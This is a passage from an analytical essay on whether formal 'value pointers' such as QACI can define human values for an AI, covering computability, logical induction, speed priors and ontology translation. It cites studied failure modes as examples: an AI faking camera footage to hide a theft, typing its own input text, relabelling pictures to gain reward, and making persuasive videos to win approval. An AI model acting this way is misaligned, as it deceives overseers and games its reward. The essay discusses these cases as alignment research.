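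Our world still gets less weight the more bits its laws take to state. Suppose they take 1,000 bits and the universal program starts on every shorter program first, so that it reaches our world after roughly 2^1,000 steps. If weights fall with the square of the number of steps, our world gets a weight of about 1/4^1,000. QACI applies roughly the same penalty for 1,000 bits of starting tape. Leake likewise says the two approaches lead to much the same mathematics.

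The universal program also runs every computable false version of our physics, including ones with near-copies of the laptop, and the search still has to tell these apart. Because the program switches between unrelated worlds, one event can come before another in the run without affecting it, which makes "the earliest match" harder to interpret.

QACI uses two large collections of data to help locate the random file. The formulas first find a world-state that contains the older collection, which includes a dump of Wikipedia, and then look for the file in that state's future. They find the newer collection separately, and require its world-state to be in the future of the file's world-state more than the other way round. A character in Leake's dialogue calls this comparison "a bit hacky".

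Coarse physics is not a major obstacle here, since Wikipedia's text is stored in the same kind of memory as the file. False physics matters more. If the laws are deterministic and slightly wrong, history will probably go differently, and nobody will write exactly the same encyclopedia. If slightly wrong laws allow many branches, the exact text can still appear in some of them. So a branching theory that is wrong about some obscure particle could still produce the text, while a deterministic theory that is just as accurate in every laboratory test might not.

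The text could also appear in a world without people if the starting conditions spelled it out. But if the text compresses to 100 billion bits, writing it into the starting conditions divides the hypothesis's weight by about 4^(100 billion). Leake also decided against letting ξ share information with the text, because *f* could then return the text as a constant without finding it in the world.

### What happens after the file changes?

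Finding a file requires only a good enough snapshot of the world, but a counterfactual query also requires a rule for what happens next. Suppose the toy grid follows the rules of the Game of Life, with its two blocks side by side and each block read row by row. In the pattern 0101 1010, the live cells form a square in the middle, which never changes. In 1010 0101, they form two separate pairs at the outer edges, and all of them die at the next step. Both patterns have counts of 2 and 2, so the counts alone don't determine the next counts.

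Storing each bit in a whole block works better, as long as the blocks are far enough apart. An isolated 2×2 square of live cells lasts forever, and if one of its cells is missing, that cell comes back at the next step. A model that records only counts can therefore read the file and correctly predict that it will stay the same. The model may still fail when other live cells approach the file, as they would if a machine in the grid were reading it.

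Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, give an exact test for whether a coarse model predicts correctly. For every starting state, running the detailed system and then coarse-graining the result must give the same answer as coarse-graining the starting state and then running the coarse model.

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for valid coarse models of the 256 simplest cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each update based on their own state and their two neighbours'. They found such models for 240 of them, and don't know whether the other 16 failed for a deep reason or for lack of computing power. In one success, a seemingly random automaton called rule 146 becomes predictable if you group its cells in threes and record a 1 only when all three are 1. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and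 the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that the chance of finding a valid coarse model approaches certainty as the scale gets coarser.

A coarse model can pass the test by discarding everything of interest, so passing does not show that a pointer could use the model. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, but one of its valid coarse models records only whether each group of five cells is 01010. The rule never produces that pattern, so after the first step the coarse model correctly records only zeros, which are useless for finding a file or an answer.

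QACI needs a coarse model that still represents the files and predicts the effects of changing them. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) calls a coarse level causally closed when interventions at that level are enough to guarantee particular outcomes at that level. In its example, a program executes c = a + b, and the value of c depends on a and b but not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors. A level is informationally closed when microscopic details don't improve predictions about it. *Emergence* (2025) reports that Rosas and colleagues proved the two kinds of closure equivalent.

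Computers are built to have such a level, so a coarse model could probably represent how the question gets from the memory chip to the screen. The person reading the screen is harder to model, because nobody knows which coarse description of a brain is closed, if any is. Rosas and colleagues leave open whether the brain runs anything like software. They also warn that the states their method identifies support counterfactual conclusions only if the system is fully observed, which no living brain is.

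QACI can't search for an exact copy of the answer, because nobody knows it in advance. So it also requires the answer to carry a matching signature of 2^31 bits, which the user's computer calculates from both the question and the answer. If a model gets one letter of the answer wrong after the computer has calculated the signature, the two no longer match, so damage is unlikely to go undetected. But the signature doesn't help if the model gets the person's decision wrong, because the simulated computer will sign the bad answer too.

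The world model's physics also matters for the signature. Leake and Persson want the signature to take too much computation for the AI to calculate, and suggest that it might require a quantum computer. If it does, a classical model could predict the person's every keystroke and still fail to produce a valid signature in any reasonable number of steps.

If a hypothesis contains the question's file but hardly ever produces a signed answer, that is a sign that its physics or its version of the person is wrong. QACI doesn't count this against the hypothesis, because it rescales the answers found at each location. Leake's reason is that users may need long, complicated deliberations, whose results are hard to find even when everything has gone well. But suppose that in one hypothesis the person answers normally, and in another the only signed answer comes from a one-in-a-billion accident. If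 the question were equally easy to find in both, their answers would get equal weight.

The formula for what comes later has a separate problem in deterministic worlds, because it always runs the universe from its beginning. A deterministic universe never reaches the altered state that contains the new question, so the formula gives that state no future and the query has no answer, even if the laws are perfect. Starting a new run from the altered state would fix this.

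## Can a finite AI act on a definition it cannot compute?

QACI's formula sums over entire universes, each run forward from its first moment, and the AI that must act on it is a computer inside one of those universes. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* calls an earlier version of the definition "highly uncomputable". So even if the formula refers to the right person, the AI might be unable to find out what that person would answer.

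### The objection from chaos

*To MIRI-style folk, you can’t simulate the universe from the beginning*, a critique of QACI and its predecessor PreDCA, argues that greater intelligence would not make such a simulation possible. The AI's computer has to fit inside the universe it is simulating, and chaos magnifies small errors in the starting conditions. If the errors in a weather model doubled every day, forecasting the weather a year ahead would require starting measurements about 10^110 times as precise as the forecast. The post concludes that a definition that finds a person by running the universe from the beginning is useless to any finite AI. It recommends describing only a patch of space and time around the user and the AI, with conditions specified at its edges.

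In the comments, Leake answered that there might be enough room, because the part of the universe that could have affected us so far is smaller than the part we could reach in the future. A future quantum computer might therefore simulate our entire past, though Leake admitted that finding the universe's starting state could take exponentially long. The post's author doubted that any computer will ever work out, to five decimal places, the air temperature 500 feet above a certain point on the ocean at the moment the apple hit Newton's head. The information has scattered into heat. This doubt seems right, and in any case a computer of that size would come too late for an AI that has to choose its first action.

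Leake's better reply, also given in the dialogue, is that the AI can guess a formula's value without running the computation. Leake doesn't know what a neighbour was thinking about at noon yesterday, but considers French things more likely than Korean ones. An AI could make similar guesses about a formula's value and refine them as it learns more. This persuaded the post's author that the definitions "do not break in the way I thought they did".

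A finite AI even has an advantage over AIXI, the idealized agent built on the universal prior, because the world containing the finite AI can be computable. No program can compute AIXI, so a world that contains an AIXI agent lies outside AIXI's own hypothesis class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that AIXI's predictions in such a world need not converge to the truth. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI also treats itself as outside its environment. A real AI is a program, and *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models such an agent as one of the computations that its environment carries out. If the rest of the world is computable, adding this agent keeps it computable, so QACI's hypotheses can include the world in which its AI is running.

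### What would count as a good guess?

*The formal goal is a pointer* goes further and says that the "not computable" objection is irrelevant, because a capable enough AI will find human values by a cleverer method than running the process in its goal. This assumes that the AI can work out the result of that process without running it, which is the point in dispute.

A character in Leake's dialogue objects that people guess well about other people because they are people, and an AI is not. The reply is that the AI can ask someone. It probably wouldn't need to, but being able to ask means it can make reasonable guesses. This reply works for everyday questions, but nobody has much experience of how a person would score an AI's possible actions after passing notes through hundreds of copies of the same week. Still, people can guess that almost anyone would give a low score to killing everybody,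 and even that crude guess rules out the worst actions.

It is harder to say when an approximate prediction of the person's answer is valid. Suppose the true answer is 500 words long and the AI's prediction leaves out one "not". The prediction has 99.8% of the words right but may mean the opposite. Deciding which mistakes matter seems to require a second definition of what the person values, which the pointer was supposed to make unnecessary.

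The AI can score actions under many possible answers instead of relying on one approximate answer. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the person's deliberation ends in one scoring function and a 30% chance that it ends in another. Plan A scores 1 under the likelier function and 0 under the other, so its expected score is 0.7. Plan B scores 0.8 under both. The AI chooses B, although it would choose A if it used only the likelier function. This method doesn't require a definition of how close two answers are, because each possible answer is itself a scoring function.

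QACI is meant to let the AI improve its guesses about a formula's value without changing its goal. Leake leaves uncertainty about mathematics to the AI and keeps it out of the formula, so the formula has one definite value. The outcome then depends on how good the AI's probabilities are.

A commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer* asked what would stop the AI from making a catastrophic mistake while it is still too limited to understand its goal but confident enough to act. Someone replied that an AI will probably be more rational than an equally intelligent person, because evolution rewarded people for deceiving themselves, but was only 60% confident in this and would not have staked the universe on it. Another commenter added that an AI able to guess correctly about simulated universes could also guess correctly about nanotechnology, so it would be dangerous well before anyone had checked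 its guesses about the person.

### Betting on mathematics

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the value of a well-defined mathematical expression that would take too much computation to evaluate. Ordinary probability theory does not allow it, because the laws of probability require you to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of any premise that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, and the same is true of every other digit, so a perfect Bayesian would already know them all.

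*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known theory of logical uncertainty, which treats probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. If the statement costs 30 cents and its negation costs 50 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure to collect $1, without knowing what the statement says. A logical inductor is a reasoner that sets prices so that such opportunities don't last. No trading strategy that runs in a reasonable time (polynomial in the number of days) can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking a limited amount.

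Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that produces such prices. Each day it takes trading strategies from a growing list, limits their budgets and merges them into one trader. It then searches for prices at which this trader gains at most 2^-*n* dollars on day *n*, whether the open statements turn out to be true or false, so the gains over all days add up to less than $1.

These prices reflect patterns long before anyone could prove the individual statements. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes far too long to run. The prices of the three possible outputs will eventually add up to about $1, even while the reasoner can't tell which output is correct. If no fast strategy can predict the digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for later and later digits. An AI reasoning about a person it can't simulate needs a similar skill, and in the QACI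 sketch, Leake says that "something like logical induction" should do the approximating.

The guarantees concern what happens eventually, but a pointer's AI has to act on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you set all its prices on the 23rd day to zero. The same is true of any finite set of days, including the day on which QACI's AI picks its one action. Waiting longer eventually helps, but no program can calculate how long is enough. If a program could calculate when the price of each provable statement would be close to $1, it could also decide which statements are provable, which is impossible.

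The theory gives a stronger guarantee when a reasoner gets feedback. If it assigns probabilities to a long series of similar statements and later learns which are true, its errors average out to zero. Weather forecasters improve in this way. An AI using a value pointer could practise on thousands of small questions about the person, but it would never learn the true answer to the question that decides its action.

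Some statements about the definition may have neither a proof nor a disproof. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if shares paid out only on a proof, their prices would measure whether a statement is provable. Logical induction instead values shares in every world consistent with the proofs found so far, so the prices of an unprovable statement and its negation still add up to $1 in the long run. Such a price never settles at 0 or 1, and the AI can use it to calculate an expected score, but no later discovery will show that the price was bad.

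Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend their algorithm for practical use and describe its running time as "abysmal". They present it, like Solomonoff's theory, as a standard for judging methods that a real computer could run.

### Preferring fast programs

Another approach is to change the prior so that a computer can calculate it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior is based on the postulate, stated in *The New AI*, that everything that takes longer than *t* steps to compute, by any method, has a total probability of at most some constant divided by *t*. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies Schmidhuber's prior and a simpler variant, in which a program of *L* bits that takes *t* steps to produce the data has weight 2^-*L*/*t*.

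Both priors are computable, unlike the universal prior. When a deterministic program can generate the data in polynomial time, the total number of mistakes each prior makes grows only logarithmically with the length of the data. Filan and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for random sources, but only for their variant.

A prior can be computable but impractical to compute. The method that Filan and colleagues give for Schmidhuber's prior takes time exponential in the length of the data, and the limit they derive for a 100-bit string is above 10^60 steps. Their method for the variant is exponentially slower. When a fast program generates the data, Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time, but the time limit includes a factor of 2^(2*L*), where *L* is the program's length in bits, so the factor for a 1,000-bit program is 2^2,000.

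In general, no method can compute either prior in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues prove this with the trick Dai used against the universal prior, a sequence in which each symbol is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. If the predictor ran in polynomial time, a program could also generate this sequence in polynomial time, so the predictor should make few mistakes on it. But it would be wrong every time, which is a contradiction.

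A running-time penalty can also change which hypothesis gets the most weight. Suppose an exact simulation of the universe takes 10^120 steps to reach the data, and a coarse simulation takes 10^20 steps but needs 200 more bits to describe its shortcuts. Under the universal prior, the exact simulation has about 10^60 times the weight of the coarse one. Under the variant's rule, the coarse simulation gains a factor of 10^100, which leaves it with about 6 × 10^39 times the weight of the exact one. QACI's own weights are roughly the squares of these, so they rank the hypotheses in the same order.

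Even so, a factor of 10^100 in running time is equivalent to only about 332 bits of program length, far too few to offset the difference if a direct model of a woman's brain needed a billion more bits than the laws of physics. But the penalty on running time can easily determine which version of the same physics is preferred. It favors programs that skip calculations that don't affect the data, including those behind the woman's unused dispositions.

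It therefore matters whether the speed prior is part of the AI's reasoning or its goal. An AI that uses fast programs only to make guesses can replace a bad guess later. If the definition itself penalizes slow programs, the fast program's version of the woman is correct by definition. Ku similarly wanted an AI to have an accurate concept of whatever it approximates.

Whether any efficient method could imitate the universal prior for all data depends on an open question in cryptography. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) proves that Solomonoff-style prediction takes only polynomial time if there is an efficient way to estimate the length of the shortest program that produces the data within a time limit. But *Learning with Simulators* (2026) explains that being able to calculate the probabilities of such a time-limited prior is roughly equivalent to one-way functions not existing.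 Much of cryptography relies on these functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Learning with Simulators* avoids the obstacle by sampling from the prior instead of calculating its probabilities.

But a pointer's AI only has to understand one person in one world, not predict everything, and it can do much of the work once and reuse the results. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that AIXI's definition ignores the savings from reusing earlier computations. Those savings could be large for QACI, which repeatedly returns to the same person in the same week. Brute force looks much less promising. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), algorithms that approach AIXI do improve with more computing power, but simple versions need rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence.

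Limited computing time also changes what looks random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) divides data into the structure that an observer can extract within a given time and the remainder, which looks like noise to that observer. The output of a good random-number generator is nearly all noise to anyone without enough time to search for the short program that generated it. An AI that can't compute the formula's answer should likewise spread its probability over the possible answers, even though the formula has only one.

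### Good on average, bad on rare questions

Today's large neural networks are a more realistic candidate for the AI's predictor than any speed prior. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers now regularly cite Solomonoff's theory when trying to explain deep learning. A network trained to predict sequences from many sources approaches the weighted mixture of those sources. With the right weights, this mixture is the universal predictor, which real networks only approximate.

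Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, bounded the extra prediction error of a network that approximates the ideal mixture. Let η be the network's extra loss in bits compared with the ideal mixture, averaged over all the sources. The extra squared error in its predictions, averaged in the same way, is at most a small multiple of η. But for a single source whose shortest program has *K* bits, the extra error can be as large as η × 2^*K*, up to a constant factor. They proved that for infinitely many sources, some such network has an error this large.

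For example, suppose the mixture assigns a probability of one in a billion to a particular text opening. The network could be changed so that, after this opening, it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each of the next million bits. This adds at most one bit of loss per prediction, or a million bits in total, but only in one text in a billion, so the average loss per text rises by at most 0.001 bits. The change would be hard to detect in a test of average accuracy, but anyone who started a text with that opening would get about 125,000 characters of nonsense.

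An opening in which a readable question replaces QACI's random file is a rare one of this kind, because it never occurred in the history the AI learns from. Li and Teng's results suggest deliberately including rare but important cases in the training data as a partial remedy. If the opening had a probability of one in a thousand, the same 0.001 bits would allow for only one coin toss. Rehearsing the week with real questions would also help, although nobody could rehearse a deliberation that runs through hundreds of weeks.

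Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, studied sequences of the form *x*₁, *f*(*x*₁), *x*₂, *f*(*x*₂), and so on, which resemble a record of questions and answers. The function *f* is fixed, but the strings *x* can be anything. The universal predictor's errors on the answers alone, each raised to any fixed power above 1, still have a finite total. The bound on that total grows only polynomially with the length of *f*'s program if *f* runs within a fixed time limit, and exponentially otherwise. This is encouraging for a pointer, since nobody needs a theory of where the questions come from. But the result limits only the total error, so the predictor could still get the most important question very wrong.

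Two AIs with the same definition and the same data might also never agree. With the exact universal prior, the choice of programming language matters less as data accumulates, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) shows that computable approximations to the prior don't always converge with each other. More evidence might therefore never correct an unlucky choice of approximation.

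### How strong search exploits errors

If the AI's estimated score for every action is within ε of the true score, the action it chooses is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the estimate can be at most ε too high for the chosen action and at most ε too low for the best action. With ε = 0.01, the AI loses at most 0.02, even if it searches through a trillion actions.

Estimates that are only good on average give no such protection. Suppose a million actions all have a true score of 0.5, and the AI's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. About two thirds of the estimates are within 0.1 of the truth, but the highest is about 0.99. With only a thousand actions, the highest would be about 0.82. In both cases, an AI that picks the action with the highest estimate overestimates that action's score, but it loses nothing by picking it because all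 the actions are equally good.

The AI can also take one familiar action, which it knows has a true score of 0.9. If it compares this action with a thousand unfamiliar ones whose true score is 0.5, there is about a 3% chance that one of them looks better. If it compares it with a million, about 32 will look better, and the AI will almost certainly choose one of them, even though its estimates are no less accurate than before.

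The damage depends on how the errors differ between actions. A mistake that adds 0.2 to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. An AI can also correct for independent errors if it knows how large they usually are. Suppose it also knows that the true scores of unfamiliar actions vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.02. By Bayes' theorem, an action that appears to score 0.99 might then have an expected true score of about 0.52, so the AI sticks with the familiar one. But the size of its errors is hard to learn if the AI never finds out the true scores.

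Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, extended Li and Teng's analysis to an AI that plans with its predictions. Such an AI is drawn to the situations about which its model is too optimistic, and training may rarely have covered them. Suppose a plan leads to each situation at most *c* times as often as training did, except with probability δ. If results are scored from 0 to 1, the error in the plan's predicted value is at most

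δ + √(ln 2 × *c* × η / 2).

With η = 0.001 bits, δ = 0 and *c* = 10, the error is at most about 0.06. With *c* = 1,000 it could be 0.59, which would make the prediction nearly worthless. Leake expects the AI to launch a better AI. If nothing like that happened in training, δ is 1 and the formula gives no guarantee.

Asking for help is safer in such cases, and Suwandi also calculated how an AI with imperfect estimates can decide when to ask. Suppose an ideal agent would hand control to a human mentor whenever the value of carrying on was below 0.6, and the AI's estimates are within 0.05 of the truth. If the AI hands over whenever its estimate is below 0.65, it will do so in every case where the ideal agent would. It will also sometimes ask unnecessarily, when the true value is between 0.6 and 0.7. But in a situation that was very rare in training, the estimate may be off by far more than 0.05,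 which would make this margin too small.

QACI's AI takes only one action, but *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* points out that this action can be a request to run the AI again with different inputs. An AI that suspected its best-looking plan was an error could ask for another run with more data about the person. To do this, it would have to recognize that its estimate was unreliable and expect that the person would rather wait.

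## Can the pointer be defined inside a learned model that keeps changing?

An AI that predicts the world well needs a model of it anyway, so designers could skip the search through hypothetical universes and attach the pointer to that model. Suppose a neural network learns from large amounts of text, video and sensor data, including years of one woman's letters. Some of its internal variables presumably track what she believes and how she reacts. Without having to write down any physics, the designers can mark the data where she answers a question, find the variables that respond, and define the goal in terms of them.

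But the network keeps learning, and it may later represent the same world with different variables while the goal still refers to the old ones.

### Diamonds without atoms

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's research agenda, illustrates the problem with the simple-sounding goal of producing as much diamond as possible. The AI's designers define diamond by its atomic structure. If the AI's world model is built from atoms, a routine can count the ones that form diamond. Atoms are much harder to find in a program that models quantum physics. The paper calls the general task of finding a goal's ontology inside a world model "ontology identification".

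A goal can stop referring to its intended object without any visible error. If the routine finds no atoms in the new model, it may return zero for every plan, which gives the AI no reason to prefer one plan to another. Or it may match something else that the new model happens to store in the same format, and the AI will make as much of that as it can.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers two ways to avoid the problem and rejects both. Designers could forbid the AI to change its ontology, but such an AI would not be very powerful. Or they could define the goal over the AI's own inputs, which stay the same whatever the AI learns, but an AI with such a goal may manipulate its inputs. For example, if the goal refers to whatever text arrives from the woman's account, the AI can type the text itself.

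Leake wants a purely mathematical goal because an AI's ontology can change. A goal that points to things inside the AI's model may work up to some level of capability and then break, whereas Leake wants one that is right from some level onwards.

A pointer into a model that keeps changing faces this danger, but a learned model doesn't have to change. A trained network is a finite list of numbers, so a designer can copy it on a particular day and write "this copy's output for this question" into the goal. That output is mathematically defined, like the number of primes below a bound, so no later discovery can change it. But nothing can correct the copy either, and Ku's definition has the same weakness when someone supplies a poor world model.

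In QACI, the AI uses its changing model only to make guesses about a fixed formula. But the formula still needs a rule for finding the woman's file in each hypothesis, so the translation problem moves from the AI's model to the hypothesis class.

The diamond example may also overstate how easily a pointer to a person would break. If Carroll is right about the physics of everyday life, an AI could replace the atoms in its model with something more fundamental and still make nearly the same predictions about what she will type. Further training seems more likely to cause trouble. To save space, it might merge the variables for her with those for similar people, or split them into dozens of separate habits.

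### Matching old states to new ones

De Blanc proposes translating the goal whenever the model changes. The method handles models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to another hidden state with certain probabilities, and that state produces an observation.

Let φ be a map from new states to old ones and ψ a map in the other direction. Both can be uncertain, so a single state may map to several states with different probabilities. For each action, *T* is a model's table of probabilities for the next state, and *A* is its table of probabilities for observations. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. A good pair of maps meets these conditions as nearly as possible:

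- ψ*T*₀φ is close to *T*₁. If you translate a new state into the old model, predict the next state there and translate the result back, you get what the new model predicts.
- φ*T*₁ψ is close to *T*₀, which is the same test in the other direction.
- *A*₀φ is close to *A*₁, and *A*₁ψ is close to *A*₀, so matching states produce the same observations.

De Blanc measures closeness by relative entropy and has a program adjust the maps until it can't reduce the total any further. Each new state then gets the average score of the old states it maps to.

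In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs gives the scores below. The last column applies the same map to a goal de Blanc didn't consider, standing on the third of the four old squares.

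| New square | Matching old square | Score if the goal is old square 4 | Score if the goal is old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal is preserved. The method uses only what each state predicts, never a label such as "right end". The other goal is ambiguous because old square 3 was both third from the left and second from the right. The map scores second from the right higher and gives third from the left half credit.

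The middle square comes back as itself only 28% of the time when translated to the other model and back, though De Blanc says the round trip nearly recovers the starting point. The program also reached several different solutions from different random starts, so the translated goal can depend on the start. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, says it would take too much computation for large models, and leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change.

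Translating a goal from an old model to a new one causes a worse problem when the goal points to a person. Suppose the old model has a single state for "she replies", and the new model has separate states for "she replies" and "a program replies in her name". If both new states produce the same text and lead to the same later observations, the best map sends both to the old state. Under the translated goal, the two replies are then equally good, even though the new model distinguishes them.

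### What two models have to share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask in *Natural Latents* when a translation is guaranteed to exist. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that is not directly observed, such as the bias of a coin. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but their latent variables may be completely different. Alice wants to be certain that anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent variable can work out the value of hers, whatever variable Bob has chosen.

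The theorem assumes that the two models give the same probabilities to *X*₁ and *X*₂. It also assumes mediation, which means that once you know a model's latent variable, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy, which means that you could work out its value from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent.

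For example, two distant portions of gas in the same container have almost nothing in common except their temperature, which a careful measurement of either portion reveals.

The proof uses the fact that all the information *X*₁ and *X*₂ share has to pass through Bob's variable. If each observation on its own reveals Alice's variable, then her variable is part of what they share, so Bob's variable must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent variable. Alice's guarantee has to cover those choices too, so each observation must determine her variable.

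Real variables meet these conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure how far redundancy fails by the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Alice's variable after seeing just one observation. If this is at most *r*, and Bob's variable misses perfect mediation by *m* bits, then knowing Bob's variable leaves at most *m* + 2*r* bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

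The same calculation works for a person. Suppose a woman is equally likely beforehand to be cautious or bold, and each of her answers has a 60% chance of matching her temperament. One answer leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about her temperament, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. A batch of 100 answers leaves about 0.08 bits. If the observations are two such batches, any model that fully explains what they have in common must contain enough information about her temperament to leave at most about 0.17 bits of uncertainty.

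The theorem doesn't guarantee this for a disposition that never shows in her answers, such as her refusal to decide the world's future alone. Bob could use *X*₁ itself, which amounts to storing a transcript, and his model would then lack the disposition. But if two brain scans taken a year apart each revealed the disposition, any model that explained what the scans had in common would have to include it.

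Natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the translation. Its assumption of equal predictions is also a problem, because an AI usually changes its ontology after the old one makes a wrong prediction. But Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the two chosen observations, so a designer could choose parts of the world that the old model already predicted well, possibly including ordinary human behaviour.

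They are fairly optimistic about concepts in general. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests the babies have already picked out the likely meanings, and different neural networks seem to arrive at similar internal representations. This is better evidence about concepts such as "person" than about the character of one person.

### The truth or what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies how to read facts out of a learned model that people don't understand. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A learned predictor takes in camera footage and a possible plan, and outputs what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. A plan that puts a fake image in front of the camera could get the best rating even if a thief has taken the diamond.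 But the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere to predict the footage correctly.

The researchers want to train a "reporter", an additional part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Training could produce either of two reporters.

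- **A direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point with the diamond and reports whether it lies inside the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad.
- **A human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the footage, and reports that.

People can label only the cases in which they are sure what happened. In those cases the translator and the simulator give the same answers, so they score equally well in training. If people ever mislabel a case, the simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake.

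A preference for simplicity may make matters worse. One comment on *implications of automated ontology identification* notes that a strict simplicity requirement could exclude the direct translator, since the translator may have to work from an enormous predictor. A limit on computing time might favour the translator, because it can reuse work the predictor has already done. Another comment there is more hopeful, because people learn each other's concepts from very few examples and can tell when someone has "got it". But people start with similar brains and lives, and an AI may not.

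The human simulator is less of a problem for a formal value pointer than for the vault, because the pointer is defined by what a person would say, which is what the simulator computes. Christiano's 2012 recipe relies on something very similar to this simulator. The simulator becomes a problem again if the person's answer depends on what the AI shows them. For example, if the goal is whatever the woman would approve after watching a video, the AI benefits from making the video persuasive. QACI instead uses her answer to a question posed in a week before the AI existed, and that answer is a piece of mathematics rather than a judgment of a video. A designer who attaches a pointer to a learned model should likewise attach it to her answer to a fixed question.

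That still leaves a choice between what she decided and what ended up in the answer file. The two match in every honest record, so the training data can't show which one the designer meant.

### When one concept becomes several

In the AI safety podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP), Armstrong calls it "model splintering" when the features behind a goal stop occurring together. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept sensibly to the new situation. Cases range from easy, such as a familiar car in a new colour, to hard, such as a complete change of ontology.

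Armstrong describes an AI that learned its reward from pictures in which smiling people had the word "happy" written on them and the others had the word "sad". As long as face and word matched, nobody needed to specify which one determined the reward. Then the AI gained the ability to change the words, and it produced unsmiling people labelled "happy". Armstrong's group wants an AI in this position to notice that the faces and words no longer match and to generate several candidates for what its reward might mean.

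There could be hundreds of candidate features. If every training picture shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other, people see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a single curve of either digit would also sort the pictures. New pictures help even without labels. If many of them show a zero above a one, they reveal that the top and bottom digits can differ, while the parts of each digit still belong together. Someone still has to choose between the top digit and the bottom digit.

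An old concept in physics usually has one natural successor. Relativity changed the meaning of energy, but left little doubt about what should count as energy. But temperature has two successors, the physicist's derivative of energy with respect to entropy and the feeling of warmth. "What this woman would say" could split in the same way. In today's data, her body, the pattern of activity in her brain and the user of her account always go together. A later AI might copy the pattern or take over the account, and then the designer couldn't tell from the records which one the goal refers to. A pointer to one past week largely avoids this problem, because nobody could copy her brain at the time.

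Armstrong has also sketched a formal test for whether a concept survives a change of model. In his example, an old model relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, and a new one describes the gas as bouncing atoms. He translates the new model's predictions into the old terms and compares the two models' probabilities. If they agree exactly, the new model has only added detail. If they differ, perhaps because the gas contains several kinds of atom, the old model was partly wrong and its concepts may need adjusting.

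This formalism is so general that Armstrong finds it easy to construct examples where extrapolation works and others where it fails. He knows of no theory that implies extrapolation must succeed or fail with human values, and he considers the question mainly experimental.

### Planets without gravity

All these repairs assume that a learned model contains something that corresponds to the person. An experiment shows that accurate predictions don't ensure this. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems it had not seen.

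The researchers then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that described its outputs. Newton's formula is the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. In one sample of solar systems, the search returned the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times one of the masses, which doesn't involve distance. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. The search found the correct law every time for a comparison network that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

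Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on transcripts of the board game Othello. When they had one reconstruct the board, it often got the position wrong, but the legal moves on its reconstructed board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had kept enough information about the board to predict the next move, and it tended to treat different boards with the same legal moves as alike.

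A model trained to predict a woman's next word could similarly merge two states of mind that produce the same everyday words but different answers to the pointer's question.

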